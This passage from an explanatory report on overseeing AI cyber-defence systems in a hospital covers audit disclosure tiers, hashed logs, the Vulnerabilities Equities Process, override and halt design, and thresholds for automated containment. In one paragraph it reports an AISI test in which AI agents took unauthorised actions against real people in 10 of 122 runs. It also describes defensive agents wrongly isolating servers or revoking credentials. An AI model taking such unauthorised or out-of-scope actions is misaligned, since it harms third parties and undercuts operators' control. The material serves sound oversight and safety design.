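| Operator | The evidence behind each action while it is happening, and the status of the affected machines | Individual logins, a record of who viewed what, no bulk downloads |
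| System owner | All logs from its own network, test results, known gaps in the product, and the list of actions the system may take alone | A confidentiality clause with the supplier; access for a few named staff |
| Cleared auditor | Thresholds, raw telemetry, dismissed alerts, and a copy of the model to test | Security vetting, work on machines without an internet connection, penalties for leaks |
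| Legislature or court | The auditor's findings, reports of serious incidents, and the full record of a disputed case | Closed hearings, sealed filings, cleared staff |
| Public | What the system is for, who answers for it, how to appeal, and yearly totals | Delay, rounding, and pooling of figures from many hospitals |

The operator needs less history than the auditor but needs it within seconds, and choosing what to show on the operator's screen is a separate problem. The public tier leaves out the list of machines that the system isolates without approval, because that list would help a saboteur.

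The locked-out radiologist counts as a member of the public for most purposes, but she has a stronger claim to know about her own case. Once the hospital has confirmed who she is, it can usually give her the reason. If giving the reason would expose a decoy, someone at the hospital who took no part in the original decision could read the whole record and rule on her appeal. She would lose something by having to trust a decision based on evidence she can't see, as people do when a court relies on sealed documents, but she would lose more by having no appeal.

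Tiers also need a rule for moving information between them. A detection threshold that the hospital stopped using a year ago may no longer need protection, and a gap that the supplier has fixed can often be made public. The British government's pilot with frontier models handled disclosure in much this way. *When AI leaves the lab* reports 407 findings across nine government organisations and states that the teams fixed every critical weakness. It explains in detail one flaw that let an outsider make a government code repository run commands by posting a comment. It doesn't break the 407 findings down by severity, so readers can't tell how serious most of them were.

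### Which numbers the public can have

The number of wrongful containments is the most useful figure to publish. Alongside the total number of containments and the number of machines, it shows how often the defence interrupts legitimate work. An intruder learns almost nothing from it about how to avoid detection. If the hospital updated the figure daily, however, a saboteur could stage an attack and use a jump the next morning to confirm that it had triggered a containment and that staff had since recognised the false alarm. A yearly total avoids most of this risk. A small clinic with one wrongful containment in a year should report through a regional total, because its own figure would point to a single event.

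Overrides are just as safe to count but harder to interpret. If operators reversed no automated responses last year, the system may have been right every time, or nobody may have been watching. The hospital should therefore count three kinds of override separately: stopping an action, reversing one, and forcing one the system did not take. It should also report how many overrides later proved correct. If 38 of 40 reversals were correct, that suggests the detector needs work, whereas if only 15 were, it suggests operators are reconnecting machines that attackers still control.

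Patients can learn more about harm from the time to rollback than from either count. The median and the longest time are more informative than the average, which can mislead. If nine rollbacks take ten minutes each and the tenth takes ten hours, the average is 69 minutes, which is not close to any of them. Publishing each hospital's rollback time is also riskier than publishing the other figures, because a saboteur could use it to choose the hospital that takes longest to recover. A national body could publish the range across all hospitals and give each hospital its own result privately.

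A yearly report could also include the share of known test attacks that the system caught, but only as a single overall number. A breakdown by technique would let an intruder pick the technique the system catches least often.

Intelligence agencies already publish totals for activities whose details they keep secret. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report* describes yearly statistics, with context, on the government's use of its national security surveillance powers. Since agencies can publish totals for secret surveillance, a claim that publishing the number of server isolations would endanger national security needs a specific reason.

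### Checking a secret log with a hash

Published totals are only as reliable as the logs behind them. An auditor who examines a log two years after an incident needs to know whether anyone has edited it since. A cryptographic hash can show this without making the log public.

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to find two files that share one. The hospital could use the function as follows:

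1. At midnight, the system closes the day's log, *L*, which records every alert, automated response and override.
2. It generates a long random number, *r*, and computes *h* = *H*(*r* ‖ *L*), where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by".
3. The hospital publishes *h* somewhere it can't later change, such as a newspaper or a regulator's register. It keeps *L* and *r* secret.
4. Two years later, it gives both to the auditor.
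5. She computes the hash herself and compares it with the published one. If they match, she has the log that existed on the day of publication. If anyone has altered so much as a comma, they won't match.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the log. Suppose one day's log were a single line recording which of 500 machines the system isolated and in which minute. Only 720,000 such lines are possible, so a laptop could quickly hash them all and find the match. With a long random number in front of the line, an outsider would have to guess that number too.

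The hospital might also try to cheat by preparing two logs with the same hash, one honest and one flattering, and choosing later which one to disclose. With SHA-256, finding such a pair by the best known general method would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any existing computer could make.

The hospital can publish one hash a week, and the auditor can still check all seven days, if each day's calculation includes the previous day's hash, *h*ₜ = *H*(*h*ₜ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₜ ‖ *L*ₜ). If a court needs a single entry, the hospital can use a hash tree. It hashes each entry with a separate random number, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, which it publishes. To show that an entry belongs to the log, the hospital reveals that entry and one neighbouring hash from each level. This takes 20 hashes for a log of about a million entries, and the court learns nothing about the other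 entries.

A match proves that the log hasn't changed since its hash was published, but not that the log was accurate. If an intruder planted false telemetry on Saturday before the hash was computed, the log will still match. If the system never recorded an isolation, or someone deleted the entry before midnight, the auditor won't find it in the log. Hashing every few minutes leaves less time to delete entries undetected, and comparing the log with independent records, such as calls to the hospital's IT desk, may reveal missing entries. The register should also accept only one hash per period. Otherwise, the hospital could publish hashes for ten versions of the log and later produce whichever version it liked.

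A hash can't replace a missing file either. If CISA had published a hash of its development data at the start, auditors could have confirmed that some file once existed, but they couldn't have examined it. The hospital needs to keep its files longer than the usual delay before an audit, and to have a second copy that the people being audited don't control.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

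Some facts don't fit neatly into any tier, so someone has to weigh them one at a time. The US government has done this since 2010 for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An agency that finds one can tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it to break into an adversary's systems. The government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP).

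Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the government decides whether to disclose a flaw. The agency that found the flaw submits a description and a recommendation. A secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five days to say how disclosure or secrecy would affect their work. If they can't agree, a review board votes. If the decision is to disclose, the agency has seven business days to do so. The board reviews withheld flaws every year, or within one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting them. The board can also choose something between full disclosure and secrecy, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

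The procedure has large exceptions. An agency need not submit a flaw for review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under certain agreements, although it must report the flaw to the board's chair. The agencies also largely ignored the rules for the first few years. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, told Zero Day that only the National Security Agency (NSA) was reviewing its flaws between 2010 and 2013, and not in the way the charter required. The government kept the process classified until 2014 and released the charter in 2016 after a lawsuit. A revised 2017 charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding interest in using the flaw.

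Officials have long claimed that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence released the first public figures in its one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, including 10 it had withheld in earlier years. If 39 was 90% of the total, the government withheld only about four, but it hasn't published the total, so the public can't check. No one knows how many of the 39 flaws were later fixed, because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information, even though Congress asked for it.

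The record of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is mixed at best. It forces agencies to state reasons, gives defenders a say and prevents decisions from standing indefinitely without review. But a president can change everything except the duty to report to Congress, which is set by statute. The published figures also omit the number that would show whether the process favors disclosure or secrecy.

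AI is also changing the value of keeping vulnerabilities secret. A 2017 study by the research institute RAND, cited in Zero Day, found that one set of vulnerabilities generally survived for seven years or more. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a security researcher, Himanshu Anand, who reported a critical flaw in an online shop and learned that ten people had reported it in the previous six weeks. The article links such duplicate reports to AI tools. One shop's payment flaw may be much easier to find than the flaws intelligence agencies collect, so the contrast doesn't measure how much less time their secrets now last. It does suggest that a yearly review may be too slow.

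In July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to receive and patch vulnerabilities quickly. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it together and work with AI developers and infrastructure companies on flaws that AI has found, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Gold Eagle's stated purpose is to fix flaws, so it doesn't settle what agencies do with those they would rather keep secret. In September, Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, still treated the VEP as the process for deciding this and argued that the coming flood of AI-discovered vulnerabilities requires changes to it.

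The VEP is a better precedent for some secrets about AI defences than for others. A gap in a widely sold detector, like the one in Cylance's product, closely resembles a zero-day because telling the supplier protects every customer. A hospital's alert threshold is a different kind of secret, since publishing it fixes nothing. The VEP's more general features would still be useful for both: a written reason for secrecy, a hearing for people harmed by it, and a date for reviewing the decision.

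### Leaks, overclassification and dependent overseers

Each additional person who reads a secret could leak it, even in the most secretive institutions. *Auditing the Government's Vulnerability Stockpile* (2024), a law journal article, uses the WannaCry and NotPetya malware to illustrate the conflicting interests in government use of vulnerabilities. Both spread in 2017 with the help of an exploit that is widely attributed to the NSA and that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published, and WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England.

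That history supports limiting access to working exploits and copies of models, but gives little reason to withhold a yearly count. It is another reason to rely on secrets that staff can quickly replace, like the decoy's location. Giving auditors access only on machines they can't copy from reduces the risk further. Secrecy can also fail without a leak. The Decoder describes a Linux vulnerability that a researcher and several software distributors agreed to keep quiet for five days. Within hours, others who had independently found the same class of flaw published it.

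Overclassification is harder to prevent, because an official who releases too much may lose their career, while one who withholds too much rarely faces any consequence. Under a tiered scheme, that official could still mark information secret at any of the five tiers. The best remedy is to make publication the default for specific items. A rule could require the hospital or agency to publish its yearly totals, and require anyone who wants to withhold one to give a written reason to someone outside the programme. The declassified surveillance opinions suggest that agencies can release more than they first claim, but Congress had to pass a law to start the reviews, and Patel is not optimistic that agencies will volunteer much about AI.

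Overseers also depend on the agencies they oversee. In the lecture that Handrinos reports, Deeks acknowledged that Congress relies on the executive branch for information. The privacy and civil liberties offices inside agencies have historically lacked the access and resources they need, and Patel notes that chief AI officers have to promote AI as well as police it. She recommends that these offices have minimum staffing levels set by law and report directly to congressional committees.

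Publishing hashes of the logs would reduce this dependence, because an agency could no longer rewrite them undetected before an audit. Random sampling by the auditor would also reduce it. Neither measure would give the auditor the power to make anyone act on the findings. GAO had access and published its findings, and the department agreed to every recommendation, but GAO's page for the audit doesn't record that the department has carried out any of them.

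## How a human override is built

If an AI system wrongly disconnects a hospital's records server, only someone on duty can reconnect it while the emergency department waits. An auditor may not find the mistake until months later. The person on duty needs a command that still works, permission to use it, and a record of what the system changed. "Override" can mean any of five powers, and a product that offers one may lack the others.

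### Five powers

| Power | Example at the hospital | Software it needs | Permission it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a proposed action | The operator declines to isolate the records server | A queue that holds the action until someone answers | To approve or reject proposals for that kind of machine |
| Stop an action in progress | The operator halts a playbook before it disables any accounts | Points between steps where the playbook checks for a stop command | To interrupt running tasks |
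| Reverse a completed action | The operator reconnects the server | A record of the earlier state and commands that restore it | To change the firewall, user directory or monitoring program |
| Suspend the system | The operator prevents any new automated response | A switch outside the system and simpler monitoring to fall back on | To withdraw the system's credentials |
| Force an action the system declined | The operator isolates a server that the system considers healthy | A route to the firewall that bypasses the system's judgement | To contain machines directly |

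An approval queue needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. If a proposal to isolate the server expires after ten minutes, an unanswered request counts as a refusal. If the system instead goes ahead after ten minutes, silence counts as consent, and the hospital really has supervised automation with a delay.

A stop command works only where the software checks for one. Suppose a playbook isolates a server, ends its users' sessions and then disables 400 accounts. If an operator stops it after the first step, the sessions and accounts stay active, but the server stays offline until someone reverses the isolation. If the playbook disables all 400 accounts with a single command, it will probably finish before anyone can react. Disabling them in batches of 20 would give the operator a chance to stop it after each batch.

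Suspending the AI prevents new actions but doesn't undo earlier ones. The records server would stay offline, because the monitoring program keeps enforcing the isolation whether or not the AI is running. A saboteur would most like to steal the power to force an action, since they could use it to take the server offline without any false telemetry.

*Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026) covers most of these powers. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance with its Five Eyes counterparts in Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It recommends mandatory human approval for some decisions, monitoring and interruption while an agent works, and auditing and reversibility afterwards. The people who design or operate the system should decide which actions need approval, and the agent should have no say in it.

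That list doesn't include a way for a person to force an action the agent has declined, perhaps because the guidance covers AI agents of every kind. An agent that manages invoices usually does little harm by doing nothing. Under the same guidance, agents should stop and escalate to a person when they are uncertain. If a defensive agent stops, ransomware may keep running, so the hospital also needs a person who can act when the agent does not.

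### The authorised domain in SecODD

Operators will have fewer mistakes to correct if the system may act only under conditions that someone has approved. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, describe such conditions formally. They borrow the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. Their version for cyber defence is:

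*ODD* ⊆ *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*

*A* is the set of asset types, *T* the set of time periods, *D* the levels of data sensitivity and *P* the possible responses. Their product is the set of all combinations of the four, and the authorised domain is the subset that the organisation allows. With four types of asset, three periods, three levels of sensitivity and five responses, there are 180 combinations, of which a cautious hospital might allow 30. For example, the hospital could allow isolating a laptop at any hour but isolating the records server only when no maintenance is due.

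Kang and colleagues give the example of a company that lets its system isolate machines outside production but requires two approvals for customer-facing services. The system may never revoke credentials across the whole organisation. If its information about planned changes is missing or out of date, it may only make recommendations.

The domain can also expand in an emergency. A severe ransomware alert, combined with a fresh attestation (typically a cryptographic check that software is unmodified), may temporarily allow the system to isolate a production machine that is normally off-limits. A false alarm could also trigger this exception, because an attestation can confirm that the software is genuine without confirming that its diagnosis is right.

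Within the domain, the system is always in one of four control states:

- *Advisory*: every action needs prior approval.
- *Reversible automated*: the system acts, and a rollback can restore the earlier state within a set time.
- *High-impact automated*: the system acts on authority given in advance, and people must review the action afterwards.
- *Halt*: the system is suspended and keeps only minimal authority.

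Alarms, overrides and failed software updates can move the system from one state to another.

Kang and colleagues also want organisations to measure whether an override is realistic. They define an intervention probability:

*P*(*s*, *t*) = Pr[a qualified person overrides within τ, given state *s* and time *t*]

Here τ is the longest acceptable delay. They suggest estimating the probability from records of how quickly operators acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel was available and who was on call. Drills would be better evidence, because an operator can acknowledge an alert without being able to act on it.

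Suppose the hospital sets τ at five minutes and runs 40 drills on weekday mornings and 40 on Saturday nights. If operators succeed in 38 of the morning drills and 24 of the night drills, the estimated success rates are 0.95 and 0.60. The combined figure of about 0.78 would be wrong for both periods. With only 40 night drills, the true night rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.45 to 0.75.

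The framework requires 95% of overrides to take no longer than a set time limit, τ. The hospital must also count the nights when nobody answered, because it could get a misleading pass by timing only the overrides that eventually happened.

### SecODD's false ransomware alarm

In one of the paper's two scenarios, an agent mistakes an approved bulk migration for ransomware, as the hospital's system might. It isolates a critical application server, ends the server's sessions and freezes an account the server's software uses. This takes down a service customers rely on.

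Kang and colleagues review the incident in five steps:

1. They identify the control state, which they classify as reversible automated.
2. They compare the response with the authorised domain. It falls outside, because nobody had entered the migration.
3. They ask who could have prevented the mistake. The organisation failed to keep the agent informed of planned changes. The supplier and the infrastructure provider share some responsibility, for the product's sensitivity to changing data and for the delivery of logs.
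4. They check the safeguards. The evidence was complete, an operator could override in time, and the rollback worked.
5. They choose remedies. The agent must return to advisory mode when it lacks information about changes, and it needs two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything. Repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical asset cost it the authority to act alone.

A formula then indicates how much responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent:

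*L* = α·[action outside the domain] + β·(1 − *P*) + γ·[safeguards violated]

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. *P* is the intervention probability, and the organisation or its regulator picks the weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a *P* of 0.95, *L* is 0.515, and almost all of it comes from the missing migration entry. Kang and colleagues intend the score to guide an investigation, and it does not set damages.

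The scenario shows that a service can fail even when every part of the override works. A quick rollback shortens the outage, but a correct calendar entry would have prevented it. Requiring two signs of ransomware would help only if the signs were independent. Mass renaming and a surge in disk writes are not independent here, because a migration causes both.

Kang and colleagues applied their framework to assumptions they wrote themselves, and they call the resulting passes and failures illustrative. They did not run a defensive system or time any operators. Their classification is also open to question, because they treat the response as reversible, yet their own definitions list freezing such an account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action.

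In their second scenario, the override fails. After maintenance, the clocks on a network drift apart, so the one-time codes that staff use to sign in stop matching. The agent mistakes the burst of failures for an attack with stolen passwords, revokes credentials across the organisation, and only then asks for help. Kang and colleagues would no longer let the agent take that action and would require two people to approve any high-impact change to accounts. Meanwhile, the agent could slow down sign-in attempts or demand an extra check, which would inconvenience staff without locking everyone out.

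### Action envelopes

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a similar boundary for responses that cannot wait for individual approval. An accountable person defines a pre-authorised "action envelope", a class of actions with limits on how far the system may take them. Every action inside it must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The system takes these actions immediately, while people can veto them as they happen and check a sample afterwards. Actions outside the envelope require approval first, and if an action cannot wait for approval, the system may not take it.

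The hospital's envelope might let the system isolate up to five laptops in any ten minutes, each for at most an hour, but no servers. Even if the system were badly wrong, it could keep only about 30 laptops offline at once. Because isolation ends after an hour, a laptop isolated by mistake is reconnected even if everyone forgets about it, but so is an infected laptop that nobody has cleaned.

Reversibility is the most important of Ghanem's criteria for letting a system act without human approval, because it "converts an error into a cost". The others are the severity of the consequences, the time available, the possibility of an independent check, and the attacker's ability to influence the system's input. By these criteria, a system may block an address on its own if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a production machine on its own only if someone has tested automatic restoration.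 Otherwise a person has to approve the isolation.

For the hospital, how quickly an action must be reversible depends more on patients than on software. If the emergency department can manage with printed charts for 15 minutes and a rollback takes 40, the system should not be allowed to isolate the records server without approval, even though an engineer would call that action reversible. The drawback is that real ransomware continues to spread if nobody answers the request for approval.

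Only people may change the envelope, and the system must not be able to enlarge it. ASD's ACSC and its partners likewise advise that agents should be unable to change their own privileges. Ghanem presents the central claims as hypotheses for others to test, so no one has yet measured how much harm an envelope prevents.

Someone also has to decide which actions are safe enough to automate. Britain's NCSC published a framework in September 2026 for estimating how risky a defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the least risky first. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, these actions often advise a person and change nothing directly. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that researchers still need to find ways to prove that "low risk" actions really are low risk. For instance, before blocking every unfamiliar connection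 to its server, the hospital would have to show that it knows all the routes legitimate users take to connect.

### Exclusion and undo in a prototype

*Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (Huynh, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for schools and universities that responds to alerts by changing firewall rules. The system uses fixed criteria to choose the response. A small language model explains the alert to the administrator but cannot approve or carry out any action.

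The administrator excludes a machine by adding its address to a protected list. The system checks the list when an alert arrives and again immediately before it changes the firewall. If an alert arrives at 21:00 and the administrator protects the address at 21:10, an approval at 21:20 will not block the address.

The response then depends on the risk. If policy allows, the system can contain a high-risk source immediately. A medium-risk case waits for the administrator, and a low-risk source goes on a watchlist. The administrator's dashboard has no direct access to the firewall, so it sends each decision to a central controller. The controller checks the state of the incident and the protected list before passing the action to the only component that can change the firewall. Blocks can have a time limit, and a rollback can remove them sooner.

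The prototype records the administrator's decision separately from the technical result. An approved action can still fail, and an operator who sees only "approved" may believe that the firewall has cut off an intruder who is still connected.

If the prototype crashes during an action, its records may not show whether the action took effect. After a restart, it compares those records with the firewall's rules. If it finds the expected rule, it marks the action as complete. If the comparison is inconclusive, it puts the incident on hold for a person and does not retry the action.

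The prototype behaved as expected in all 12 tests of the protected list, all 12 tests of firewall rules and all 10 tests of human approval. It also handled two interrupted actions correctly. Huynh and colleagues used simulated alerts on a single computer and did not run a long trial with administrators. The results therefore show that the software follows its design in cases its developers foresaw, but not that an administrator could rely on it during an attack.

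Excluding machines by address is also unreliable, because many networks reassign addresses and an entry meant for the records server could end up protecting an infected laptop. The hospital would do better to identify the server by a certificate installed on it. An excluded server gets no automatic containment, so an operator has to be ready to force its isolation when it is under attack.

### Rollback scripts

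Reversing an action correctly requires knowing what the system changed. Suppose a playbook issues a command to disable 12 accounts on the records server, two of which the hospital had already disabled because their owners had left. Re-enabling all 12 would restore access for two former employees. A correct rollback re-enables the other ten, which requires the system to have recorded each account's state before it acted.

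*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) proposes a design in which the agent must write a rollback script to undo each action it suggests and attach it to the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click. Before the action is taken, a simulated copy of the network shows whether it would cause wider failures, for example by cutting off the only server that translates website names into addresses. Irreversible actions need human approval. An administrator can also use a kill switch to reduce the whole system to basic rule-based logging in under a minute.

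Their evaluation measured how fast the system loads data, raises alerts and presents a recommendation (a median of 6.3 seconds from the first warning), and how accurately it detects attacks. It did not cover any of these safeguards. The part of the system they trained could choose only investigative steps, such as querying logs or checking threat information, so it took no containment action for anyone to reverse.

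The paper also contradicts itself about when a person is involved. In one passage, the system cannot change any infrastructure until a human clicks to approve. In another, reversible containment can run automatically once a second AI component has checked the reasoning, so an operator can only reverse it afterward, not refuse it.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues count disconnecting a machine as irreversible, whereas Kang and colleagues use quarantining a machine as their standard example of a reversible action. The harm depends on the machine, so the hospital should classify each command separately for each machine.

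A prepared script can also go out of date. If the migration moves the records to a new server at 03:00, a script written at 02:00 may reconnect the old one. The script should therefore check whether the network has changed since it was written, and stop if it has. Letting the agent write the script freely is also risky, because an agent that has misunderstood the server may misunderstand how to restore it. Staff can write and rehearse templates beforehand, leaving the agent to fill in only the names of machines and accounts. Kang and colleagues would suspend the system's authority to act alone whenever a rehearsal fails or takes too long.

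ASD's ACSC and its partners use "rollback" differently, to mean returning an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. That may prevent the next mistake, but it does not reconnect a server that the agent has already isolated.

### When the stop command cannot get through

An automated response can disable its own override. If the system isolates the part of the network that contains the operator's console, the operator can no longer send a stop command. The same happens if it isolates the server that checks passwords, because the operator cannot sign in.

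Kang and colleagues require at least two independent channels for halting the system, and they want a halt to reduce the system's authority without opening new routes for an attacker. Independence matters more than the number of channels. If two channels each fail 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will be down only 0.25% of the time. If both depend on a sign-in server that is down 3% of the time, both will be down at least 3% of the time. The hospital could pair its normal console with a separate management network with its own mobile connection and accounts.

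The halt should also work without the agent's cooperation. Ghanem argues that an attacker who has compromised an AI model may have compromised every check that depends on it, so the authority to halt must come from outside the model. A simple watchdog program can trigger the halt, but a person has to set its thresholds and be accountable for them.

The NCSC gave similar advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the underlying model. The NCSC calls the advice interim and is still working on formal guidance. Harshil Parikh, a vice president at the security company Checkmarx, told Professional Security that someone must be able to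 stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting".

Cutting the connection to the model prevents the agent from planning another step, but a playbook it has already started may keep running. The hospital therefore also needs to revoke the credentials that the playbook uses.

A recent incident suggests how long a halt can take. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data transfers during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. The agents were not defending a network, and the hour excludes the time before anyone noticed. Still, a defensive agent that wrongly isolated one machine every ten seconds would isolate 360 in an hour, which is a good reason to limit in advance how fast it can isolate machines.

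### When a rollback lets the intruder back in

Restoring the earlier state is the right remedy for a wrongful containment, but after a real intrusion it also restores whatever the intruder was using. Re-enabling an account makes a stolen password work again, and a server snapshot may contain malware that the intruder installed before the snapshot was taken.

The hospital can reduce this risk by restoring the service without restoring all the old access. It might first reconnect the records server to the emergency department's workstations, with new passwords and no internet connection. Clinicians would have their charts back while analysts checked the rest. Once the analysts confirmed that the migration caused the alarm, they could run the complete rollback. Kang and colleagues ask for playbooks that specify the order of recovery and how to verify each result. Verification should include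 looking for the intruder as well as confirming that the service works.

### When an intruder takes the override account

Whoever controls the override account can undo a containment, suspend the defence or force an outage. An intruder who steals the account from an operator does not need to evade the detector. The account should therefore be separate from the one the operator uses for email and everyday work, and should require a physical security key.

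ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents receive credentials for high-impact actions only when they need them, and that the system verify a cryptographic signature on each authorised command. The hospital could apply the same rules to people. Each use of the account should alert a second person and leave a tamper-evident log entry.

Requiring two people for every override would make stolen override access less useful, but would also leave a lone night operator unable to reconnect the records server. The hospital could let one person reverse a single isolation or suspend the system for 15 minutes, and require a second person to extend the suspension. It could require two people from the start to force the isolation of a critical server, with an emergency exception that immediately notifies a manager.

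### When nothing can be undone

An override cannot recover a wiped disk that nobody copied, or undo a treatment decision that a doctor made without the patient's chart. Refusal is the only useful override for actions with such effects, so the operator must be able to refuse before the system acts. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require prior approval for those where an error would cause serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

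Defenders can often replace an irreversible action with one they can undo. The system can quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it, and staff can copy a disk before they wipe it. These substitutes take up storage and may leave more work for later, but a mistake does less damage.

The guidance also advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out letting an LLM agent isolate the hospital's records server on its own, however good the override. The guidance mainly covers agents built on language models, so the hospital could still let a fixed rule isolate the server and use the agent to gather evidence for the operator who decides whether to reconnect it.

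## When to act at once and when to wait for a person

Whether a system should isolate the records server without approval depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Acting at once will sometimes cut off a healthy server, while waiting lets a real intruder keep working until someone has read the alert. A short calculation shows which mistake is worse, and a change to the override can reverse the answer.

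### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that an alert reflects a real attack, *C* the harm done by containing a false alarm, *D* the extra damage a real attack does while a person reviews the alert, and *r* the cost of the review. We assume for now that the reviewer is always right and containment always works.

Acting at once costs *C* if the alert is false. If the attack is real, it costs nothing extra, because the reviewer would have isolated the machine anyway. The expected cost is therefore (1 − *p*)*C*. Waiting costs *r* every time, plus *D* if the attack is real, which gives *r* + *pD*. Acting at once is cheaper when

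(1 − *p*)*C* < *r* + *pD*

which rearranges to

*p* > (*C* − *r*)/(*C* + *D*)

The hospital's figures here are illustrative, and *r* is zero to begin with. For a laptop, suppose *C* is 10,000 and *D* is 90,000, because an intruder can use the laptop to reach other machines. The threshold is then 10,000/100,000, or 0.10. For the records server, suppose *C* is 400,000 and *D* is 100,000, which gives a threshold of 400,000/500,000, or 0.80. An alert with an even chance of being real should therefore trigger immediate isolation of the laptop, since the expected cost is 5,000 for isolating it and 45,000 for waiting. The same alert should not trigger immediate isolation of the server, since the expected cost is 200,000 for isolating it and 50,000 for waiting.

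A review that costs 1,000 lowers the laptop's threshold to 0.09 and barely changes the server's. If a review costs more than the mistake it might prevent, the threshold falls below zero and the system should act at any value of *p*. Blocking one outside address for ten minutes may be such a case.

The system could also dismiss the alert without showing it to anyone. Dismissal costs *pL*, where *L* is the total damage from an attack that nobody contains. A review is better than dismissal when *p* exceeds *r*/(*L* − *D*). With a review cost of 100 and an *L* of 600,000 for the laptop, a person should look at any alert with more than about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being real. Dismissal deserves as much attention as containment, because an AI tool that sorts alerts can dismiss them even if it can't isolate anything.

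### Rollback time

Much of *C* builds up while the machine is offline. Suppose the server's 400,000 consists of 40,000 that the hospital loses as soon as the charts disappear, plus 6,000 for each of the next 60 minutes. The operator spends 20 of those minutes working out that the alarm was false, and the rollback takes the other 40. If engineers cut the rollback to 5 minutes, *C* drops to 190,000 and the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.66. The system should then isolate the server at once when *p* is 0.70, even though the detector hasn't improved.

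A faster operator has the opposite effect. Attack damage builds up at 5,000 a minute, reaching 100,000 over the 20-minute review. If the operator needs only 10 minutes, *D* halves to 50,000, while *C* falls only to 340,000 because the rollback is still slow. The threshold therefore rises to 0.87, whereas a faster rollback would lower it by reducing the cost of acting.

The calculation changes again if nobody answers. In the hypothetical drills described earlier, operators overrode the system in time on only 60% of Saturday nights. Suppose that when nobody answers, a wrongful isolation lasts until morning and costs 1.5 million, while ransomware costs 3 million. The average *C* becomes 840,000 and the average *D* 1.26 million, so the threshold drops to 0.40. If good offline backups limited the ransomware damage to 300,000, the threshold would instead be 0.82, so an empty night shift is not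 always a reason to automate.

Rollback cannot reduce *C* for irreversible actions. This is a reason to require human approval for them, as Vallabhaneni and colleagues do.

### Fallible and busy reviewers

Real reviewers make mistakes in both directions. Let *m* be the share of real attacks that they dismiss and *f* the share of false alarms that they wrongly contain. The threshold becomes

*p* > ((1 − *f*)*C* − *r*)/((1 − *f*)*C* + (1 − *m*)*D* + *mL*)

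Suppose reviewers cost nothing, but dismiss 5% of real attacks on the server and wrongly contain 10% of false alarms. Suppose also that an uncontained attack costs 4 million. The threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.55, mostly because of the missed attacks. This correction overstates the case for automation if the same operator must also notice the system's mistakes. An operator who misjudges alerts will also leave some healthy machines isolated, which increases *C*.

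Reviewers also run out of time. Suppose one operator is free when two alerts arrive, one for a laptop with a *p* of 0.08 and one for the server with a *p* of 0.50. Reviewing the laptop's alert saves 2,000 compared with isolating it at once, and reviewing the server's saves 150,000. The operator should review the server's alert, and the system should isolate the laptop even though 0.08 is below its usual threshold. A review now costs whatever the operator could have saved elsewhere. If that amount is 5,000, the laptop's threshold falls to 0.05, while the server's is still 0.79. A busy SOC should therefore automate its cheapest containments first, so that its people have time to review the expensive ones.

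### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a system to choose which cases it handles and which go to a person. The simplest version sends the person every case in which its confidence is low. A better version also learns which kinds of case the person judges well. The hospital's operator may know about planned migrations but be no better than the software at recognising a disguised program. The system should then hand over a doubtful migration and keep a doubtful program, even if its confidence is the same for both. To learn this, it needs past cases that record both the person's decision and the correct answer.

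One experiment in Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) comes close to this idea, though the paper does not use the term. Canale trained a small language model to label security alerts as malicious, benign or in need of review. The model learned first from labelled examples and then through reinforcement learning, in which it produced several answers to each alert and received a score for each. Dismissing a false alarm scored 1 point, and sending it to review scored 0. Dismissing a real attack scored −1, and sending it to review scored 0.5.

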